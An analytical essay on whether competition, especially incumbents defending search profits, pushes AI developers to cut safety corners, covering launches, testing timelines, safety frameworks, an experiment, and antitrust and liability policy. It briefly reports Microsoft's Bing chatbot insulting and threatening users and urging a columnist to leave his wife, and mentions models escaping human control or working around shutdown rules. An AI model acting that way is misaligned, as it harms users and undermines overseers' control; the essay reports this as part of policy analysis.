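ChatGPT clearly made Google hurry. CNBC saw a memo telling the LaMDA team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, and a Google employee working on AI told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its timelines. It is harder to show that Google lowered its standards because it feared for its search profit.

ChatGPT's success also made the embarrassment Google had feared look less damaging, because millions of people were happily using a chatbot that often made things up. According to Bloomberg's sources, Google's leaders decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. A company with no existing profits to protect could have drawn the same conclusion and released its chatbot too.

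Some of the weakness in Google's safety work predated ChatGPT. The company had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team, in December 2020 and February 2021, and other researchers left after them. Two employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews of most products were still almost entirely voluntary. When Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, its responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs. The cuts were company-wide, so these losses don't show that Google singled out safety staff.

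Employees who speak to reporters about ethical lapses are probably more worried than their colleagues. Bloomberg also found some employees who thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. A record of how many products Google's reviewers blocked before and after ChatGPT would be a much better measure than interviews, but nobody outside the company has one. The documents show that Google meant to accept more risk, but not how much more danger its users faced.

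Dean was right that mistakes could be expensive. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day, though some investors may have been reacting to Microsoft's progress instead. Google still launched Bard six weeks later. In May 2024, it added AI answers to its main search results for American users. The answers included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks, but search revenue kept growing. A company that survives such episodes without lasting damage has less reason to fear the next one, so concern for its reputation may restrain it less over time.

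### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft was planning a chatbot before ChatGPT existed. In about May 2022, its ethicists and other employees warned in several documents that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking, according to *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, which excerpts an April 2023 New York Times report. That report draws on internal documents and accounts from 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google. It also describes two Google reviewers who tried to stop Bard, probably in the same evaluation that Bloomberg reported on, so the two reports are not fully independent.

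Microsoft introduced a chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, and began admitting people from a waiting list. Within days the chatbot was insulting and threatening users. It insisted to one that the year was still 2022, and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and he should leave his wife. On February 17 Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, because it had found that long conversations could confuse the model.

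The employees' warnings had been about other dangers, so heeding them might not have prevented this, but more testing might have. Microsoft had already tried the chatbot in India, where a user complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 that it was rude. The company later confirmed that some of its early tests there had used a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed them.

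Microsoft, which moved first and whose chatbot failed most publicly, had little search profit to lose. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google after the launch that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Microsoft did not wait, even though it had a valuable reputation among the businesses that buy its office software and had been embarrassed in 2016, when it had to withdraw a chatbot called Tay after users taught it to write racist messages.

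In March 2023, after the Bing launch, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, even if its lead is sometimes only a matter of weeks. People often quote the email as evidence of the race. It shows how at least one senior executive thought during the race, but it cannot explain the launch, which came earlier. His prediction was also poor, as Bing's share of web search hardly changed over the following year.

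Microsoft and Google said they had limited the initial release of their chatbots and built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content. Microsoft quickly limited conversations, which corrected the fault before most of its customers had used the product. This suggests that starting with a waiting list had some value.

### Late documents and shorter tests

Most leading developers publish a description of their safety tests with each major model, usually called a model card or system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI began selling its research tool Deep Research about three weeks before publishing the system card. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about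 six weeks later.

When a firm publishes its safety document late, outsiders can't check the tests before people start using the model, even if the tests were done on time. Two entrants with no older business to protect behaved much like Google, so fear of losing existing business isn't needed to explain Google's delay. Anthropic, another entrant, generally published its system cards on the day of release.

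The clearest reports of shortened testing also concern an entrant, OpenAI. It spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that in 2024 OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for its next major model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a launch date one day before Google's annual conference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with eight people familiar with the process, that staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to assess new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

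OpenAI denied cutting corners and said that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is plausible for tests that a computer can score, but less so for dangers that people discover by using a model for a long time. The change also came as rivals were catching up with OpenAI and its revenue was growing, which gave it a business of its own to defend.

Developers have sometimes held back despite competition. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, even though its rivals were close. A cyberattack using Mythos would have been easy to blame on Anthropic, so the company may have had more reason to be cautious than it would with a danger shared by several firms.

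Governments now affect release dates as well. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the American government's request, and released it publicly on July 9, 2026. Researchers comparing release dates can no longer assume that a delay reflects the developer's own caution.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had contained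 a similar exception since 2024, with a promise to press the American government for regulation if the company used it.

These clauses rest on the assumption that a second dangerous model adds little risk once a first is available. Suppose an unprotected model gives criminals a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a second model only helps the same criminals do the same things, releasing it adds almost no risk. But if it brings an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe, perhaps because it could itself escape human control, the total chance rises to 19 percent. The developer itself judges which case applies, when relaxing its safeguards would help it compete.

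A clause like this could in principle discourage developers from weakening their safeguards, since they would know that rivals might do the same. But it is more likely to have the opposite effect if developers can't see each other's safeguards clearly, because one may weaken its own in response to a change its rival never made.

Promises to pause have since weakened further. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped commitments to stop unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits, and that some now make stopping depend on what competitors do. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Two of the four are incumbents and two are entrants, so the retreat does not seem limited to firms with existing profits at risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even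 as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped grade the companies, says on the Future of Life Institute's website that they now plan to release systems even when doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". OpenAI's 2025 clause does not go that far, since it allows weaker safeguards only where the overall risk stays about the same. But a company that has given up its promise to stop even if its rivals don't has made it easier for itself to continue when doing so is unsafe.

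Microsoft has proposed stricter rules for its own models. According to THE Journal, its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around its rules. Microsoft could lose sales if customers prefer rival models that finish more tasks, although businesses that worry about losing control of their software might pay extra for the code's restrictions. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the code was published, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code is therefore evidence of what Microsoft wants customers and regulators to expect, but not yet of how the company behaves under pressure.

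### Do firms with more to lose behave better?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had seven outside experts grade nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The six areas graded include "current harms," which includes safety benchmarks, privacy and the handling of incidents, and "existential safety," which concerns plans for keeping far more capable AI under control.

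| Developer | Type | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Entrant | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Entrant | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Incumbent | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | Incumbent | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | Entrant | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Incumbent | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | Entrant | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Entrant | 0.47 | D- | F |
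| Mistral | Entrant | 0.33 | F | F |

The three incumbents score 1.40 on average and the six entrants 1.21. Among American firms, however, the entrants score higher, averaging 1.86 against about 1.67 for the incumbents. Anthropic raises the entrants' overall average considerably, as the other five average 0.92. Both the best and the worst scores belong to entrants, so a firm's founders and country seem to matter more than whether it has an older business. For example, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic partly out of concern about safety, so there is little reason to expect xAI to resemble it just because both are new.

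The theory that reputation restrains firms predicts, more specifically, that incumbents will do better on failures that customers notice than on dangers that nobody can trace to one firm. The grades weakly fit this pattern. Converted to numbers, the incumbents average 1.47 on current harms and the entrants 1.18, while on existential safety the incumbents average 0.33 and the entrants 0.43. These averages are fragile because there are only three incumbents. If Meta had received a D- on existential safety instead of an F, the incumbents would be ahead there too. The difference between the groups stands out less than the low grades overall, since no developer, old or new, scored higher than D+ on existential safety.

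Publishing more helps a firm's score, since the experts relied on public material and a company survey that only five of the nine firms answered. A careful but secretive firm could rank below a less careful, more open one. The index also leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, two of the incumbents with the most to lose. Each edition compares firms at one time, but the effect of a threat would appear as a change over time. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh, but neither suddenly faced a new rival in those months.

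### People who fall behind in a simulated race

Experiments can control the conditions that differ between real companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and told each to act for a company racing another to develop a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 people, whose average age was 28.5. About 44 percent were South African and 11 percent Polish.

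In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step, and Unsafe moves a player one and a half. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 unit, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each.

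Only a player who wins or ties risks a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the race. The chance of a setback rises with the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a nine-round race with the 90 percent maximum, two players earn 59 each if they always choose Safe but can expect only 6.8 each if they always choose Unsafe. If one of them chooses Unsafe once and all their other choices are Safe, that player wins the prize and can expect about 99.

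From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum danger was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's advance predictions that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general taste for risk would help explain their choices.

The strongest other pattern was imitation. In one statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

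The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. A player falls one step behind by choosing Safe twice while the opponent chooses Unsafe. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. This result was only just statistically significant by the usual test, and it was no longer significant when the model left out each player's first choice. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, being further behind lowered the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. A simpler model that averaged over all situations also estimated that being further behind lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe.

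One likely reason for the conflict is that players weren't randomly assigned to fall behind. Cautious players tend to fall behind because they choose Safe, and they keep choosing Safe because they are cautious. This could hide a real effect of being behind, and controlling for the first choice only partly fixes the problem. For the same reason, the results on imitation show an association but don't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

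The rules also give a losing player an unusual reason to be reckless, because someone with no chance of catching up can't suffer a setback and so earns more by choosing Unsafe. A real developer in second place can still cause a disaster and suffer the consequences. Since every participant had a rival, the experiment also can't show whether people would have been safer without one.

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reported on seven language models playing the same race. It found that the models reacted differently to being ahead or behind, and that a model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the game.

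None of the human players began with profits to protect, so the experiment tests fear of losing a race rather than fear of losing an older business. Researchers could test the second fear with a small change, giving one randomly chosen player in each pair an income that disappears if the other player wins, and giving a second group the same income without that threat. If the threatened players chose Unsafe more often, the threat to their income would be the cause. Comparing Google before and after ChatGPT can't isolate the effect of such a threat.

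## Which policies act on the defensive motive

Governments can change how easily a rival could take an incumbent's profits, how much a firm gains by being first, and who pays when a model fails, though they can't stop the incumbent from wanting to protect its profits. Such a policy can speed up the race even if it is good for customers.

### Competition law and old profits

Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly. In his September 2025 decision on remedies, he refused to make Google sell Chrome or Android, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome and the Gemini app. He also ordered Google to share part of its search index and some data about users' searches with qualified competitors. Google may still pay Apple and others to be the default, but a later order limited such contracts to one year. Google has appealed.

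Mehta wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case." No witness at the first trial had called chatbots a near-term threat to search engines. By 2025 he thought AI developers were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He saw this as a reason to avoid drastic remedies, and also to include Gemini in the ban so that Google could not repeat with chatbots what it had done with search.

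These remedies should help consumers, but they also make Google's search profit less secure. A company that can't secure exclusive distribution has to defend itself with a better product, which may mean releasing stronger models sooner. The firm in the earlier example earns 400 from an older business and 100 from AI, and faces a 5 percent hazard. It stops if rivals can't take any of the 400, but continues if more than 15 of the 400 depends on the next step. Letting Google keep paying for default placement may slow the race slightly, because that money protects search without building any AI.

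*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) argues for protecting newcomers and gives AT&T as a warning. AT&T's laboratory invented an answering machine, but the company kept it off the market for fear of harming its telephone business. The public might welcome such a delay if the technology were dangerous. But shielding Google's profits from competition would do little to make AI development more cautious now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to protect and would probably keep going. The safety case for protecting incumbents is therefore weak.

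Some competition policies could slow the race. In Gan's model, three developers race through a period in which the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a pessimistic figure taken from a published scenario. If a head start improved a developer's odds of winning only half as much, each developer would cut the share of computing power it devotes to stronger models from 50 to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent. A head start matters less when customers can easily switch to a later model. Rules that let businesses move their data and software between AI suppliers would therefore help customers and reduce the disadvantage of coming second.

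### Reviews of AI partnerships

Competition authorities have examined the incumbents' investments in newcomers but have mostly left them alone. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that it had no power to investigate Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic as mergers. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about rivals. The report led to no order against the companies.

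The Justice Department went further in the search case and at first asked the court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's backing would make it a weaker competitor, and the department dropped the request in March 2025.

Google's stake in Anthropic softens the rivalry between them, so forcing Google to sell it now would probably make Google hurry more without removing a competitor. But competition authorities worry about this softening because it can also raise prices. Barring investors from holding voting rights or receiving a newcomer's secrets would address some of their concerns while leaving the investor's financial interest in place.

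### Who pays when a model fails

Two of the racing models include conditions for liability that seem to conflict. Tan finds that a developer should have to put up twice the loss either player would suffer in a disaster. Choi and colleagues find that a developer should often pay for less than the full harm.

In Tan's model, a loss that both players share cancels out, but a penalty on the leader alone does not. In the earlier example, where each player loses 100 in a disaster, each prefers to lead once AGI is worth more than 10, but deploying it benefits the two together only if it is worth more than 60. A penalty of 200 on a leader whose AGI proves unsafe raises the value above which each prefers to lead from 10 to 60, the same value above which deployment benefits the two together.

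Choi and colleagues also count the benefit to customers. They find that a single firm makes the right decision when its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If a safe product brings the firm 100 and its customers 150, the firm should pay 40 percent of the damage. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would hold back some products worth releasing. Tan counts only the losses of the two players.

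Choi and colleagues' rule isn't enough to prevent early release when a firm has a rival. In the earlier example from their model, the firm that moves first keeps 80 percent of the market, and both firms release too early even though each faces damages of 500. Damages above 640 would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did, but they would also make a firm without rivals too cautious. Choi and colleagues would rather reduce the first mover's advantage and the similarity between firms' technologies. Since governments have few ways to do either, the researchers think direct regulation of risky releases may be justified.

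Both conditions work less well on poor firms than on rich ones if the money is due only after an accident. Suppose the law sets Tan's penalty at 200, but a newcomer could pay no more than 50. The newcomer would prefer to lead once AGI was worth 22.5, a much lower value than an incumbent that could pay in full would require. The law would then slow the incumbent and leave the lead to the newcomer.

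Tan proposes that developers place a deposit with an independent custodian before deployment, and lose the deposit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. This would constrain newcomers as much as established firms, because a firm that can't raise the deposit can't deploy. Investors who lend the deposit would also have reason to inspect the model. But the requirement would be a barrier to entry, and established firms could meet it most easily.

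Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and presents the rule mainly as a guide for disasters that society would survive. The deposit could also be smaller than the formula implies. Under the formula, the leader pays only if its AGI is unsafe, which has a one-in-five chance in the example. If a firm were certain to lose its deposit for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 40 would deter it as well as 200 does. This would work only if an inspector could tell whether the system is safe.

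### Sharing the prize

Tan also proposes giving the loser part of the winner's gains through an agreement called a windfall clause. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 42 percent of AGI's value to remove both players' incentive to deploy too early.

Prize sharing works less well on a firm with an older business to protect. The table adds an incumbent that would lose a business worth 6 if its rival deployed safe AGI first, and shows the value of AGI above which each firm would rather lead than follow.

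| Policy | Newcomer | Threatened incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 |
| Penalty of 50 for unsafe AGI | 22.5 | 16.5 |
| Penalty of 200 for unsafe AGI | 60 | 54 |
| Loser receives 25 percent | 20 | 8 |
| Loser receives 42 percent | 60 | 24 |

The penalty adds the same amount to both firms' thresholds. Sharing the new prize does not replace the incumbent's old business, so the incumbent remains much more eager to lead than its rival. A windfall clause aimed at the defensive motive would also have to compensate the loser of the race for the existing profits it lost.

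The incumbents' shares in Anthropic are a private and partial version of prize sharing. Google's stake is far smaller than the share in the example, and Anthropic receives no part of Google's gains in return. A binding clause would also be hard to enforce against a company that had just become immensely powerful. If losing paid nearly as well as winning, a firm might leave the expensive research to its rival, which would slow useful work as well as dangerous work.

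### Fewer firms, or a public one

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors make the race riskier, so consolidation can make it safer. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), limits on computing power can backfire when only a few firms compete, so Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

A merger between an incumbent and the newcomer that threatens it would also remove part of the defensive motive. But customers would have fewer suppliers, and the merged firm would have more political power to resist later rules. Corrigan warns that in an industry with few developers and nearly identical technologies, those technologies would share weaknesses. A single flaw could then affect hospitals, banks and power companies at once. A model that counts only the danger from the race does not include this risk.

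Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a benefit in a public developer that puts safety first. It could win the race with a safer system, and it might encourage private firms to slow down. The second effect depends on whether it replaces a private competitor or joins the existing ones. In the earlier budget example, two private firms each put 20 percent of their budgets into speed, and the risk of disaster is also 20 percent. If a public developer with an equal budget joins them and puts only 10 percent into speed, the private firms raise their share to 22 percent because they now have another rival. The overall risk barely changes, falling from 20 to 19.8 percent. If the public developer instead replaces a third private firm, the risk falls from 25 to 19.8 percent.

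In this example, a public laboratory would have no effect if it were too far behind to win, so it would need a budget close to those of the leading companies. It would also have to stay cautious even when politicians worried about falling behind another country.

### What competitors may agree on

In Gan's model, slowing down together would reduce the danger more than any of these measures. Three racing developers take 18 months to get through the dangerous period. A common limit on their pace, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the danger from 75 to 6 percent. Even a common limit that added no more than a year would cut it to 47 percent.

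American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts normally condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering their reasons. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a safety argument might not help even if a court did consider them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public.

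Each developer may decide on its own to pause, and Felstead sees little legal risk in a scheme under which each does so voluntarily. A formal agreement to stop carries the most legal risk. The risk falls between the two if each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses. Firms need commitments, inspections and penalties to trust one another, but these are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but its lawyers might have good reason to advise against signing any agreement to do so.

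The law has also become less clear. In late 2024 the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They have since asked for comments on new ones, and groups including the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for explicit protection for work on AI safety. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect Chinese firms copying their models. But according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Forum's director testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter the copying.

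A bill introduced in July 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would change this by letting companies agree to delay developing or releasing AI in order to reduce listed dangers, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control. They would have to notify the Justice Department first and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the danger. A court could still stop them if the delay seemed likely to increase the danger overall. In late August, FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) listed no action on the House version since its referral to a committee.

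The word "exclusively" matters for incumbents because the bill allows no more than an "insubstantial part" of an action to serve other purposes. If Google agreed with OpenAI to delay new chatbots, the pause would also protect Google's search profit, and a court might doubt that this benefit was incidental. Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). So do groups with no such profit to protect, such as Encode AI. The bill would keep companies' notices secret, making it harder for customers and smaller rivals to spot a pause that mainly served the companies taking part.

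Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that orders developers to stop when their models reach specified dangerous abilities. Companies that stopped because of such a law would not be conspiring. The law would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement, but not developers abroad. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a joint statement in which more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of that research.

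The government has so far chosen a weaker policy. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord in which the companies promise internal safety controls, outside audits and a board committee to review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding." The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. Audits could still make developers more careful. If every developer in Gan's model had to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the danger would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further, but the developers respond to the requirement by racing faster.

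Inspection can also increase risk late in a race. Tan argues that a leader has time to be careful if it can see its rivals are far behind. But a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose everything. Tan therefore recommends combining inspection with prize sharing, so that a firm about to lose has less reason to take that risk.

### Publishing what the chips really cost

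*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* proposes that companies disclose how often they must replace their AI equipment. Investors could then judge whether the companies are spreading its cost over too many years in their accounts.

Better disclosure would probably do more to reveal defensive investment than to prevent it. The data center in the earlier example is worth $2 billion a year to a company whose search business is safe and $6 billion to one whose search business is under threat. Suppose it appears to cost $1.5 billion a year but really costs $3 billion. Investors who learned the true cost would want the safe company to cancel it. The threatened company should still build it, but its investors would know that new revenue alone did not justify the project.

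Disclosure might slow the race mainly by making capital more expensive for newcomers. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside money than the incumbents do, and their cloud suppliers would have to report higher costs. If the pace of the race depends on how soon newcomers are willing to lead, this would slow the incumbents too. It would also leave the incumbents with fewer serious challengers, and disclosure would not itself make anyone test a model more carefully.
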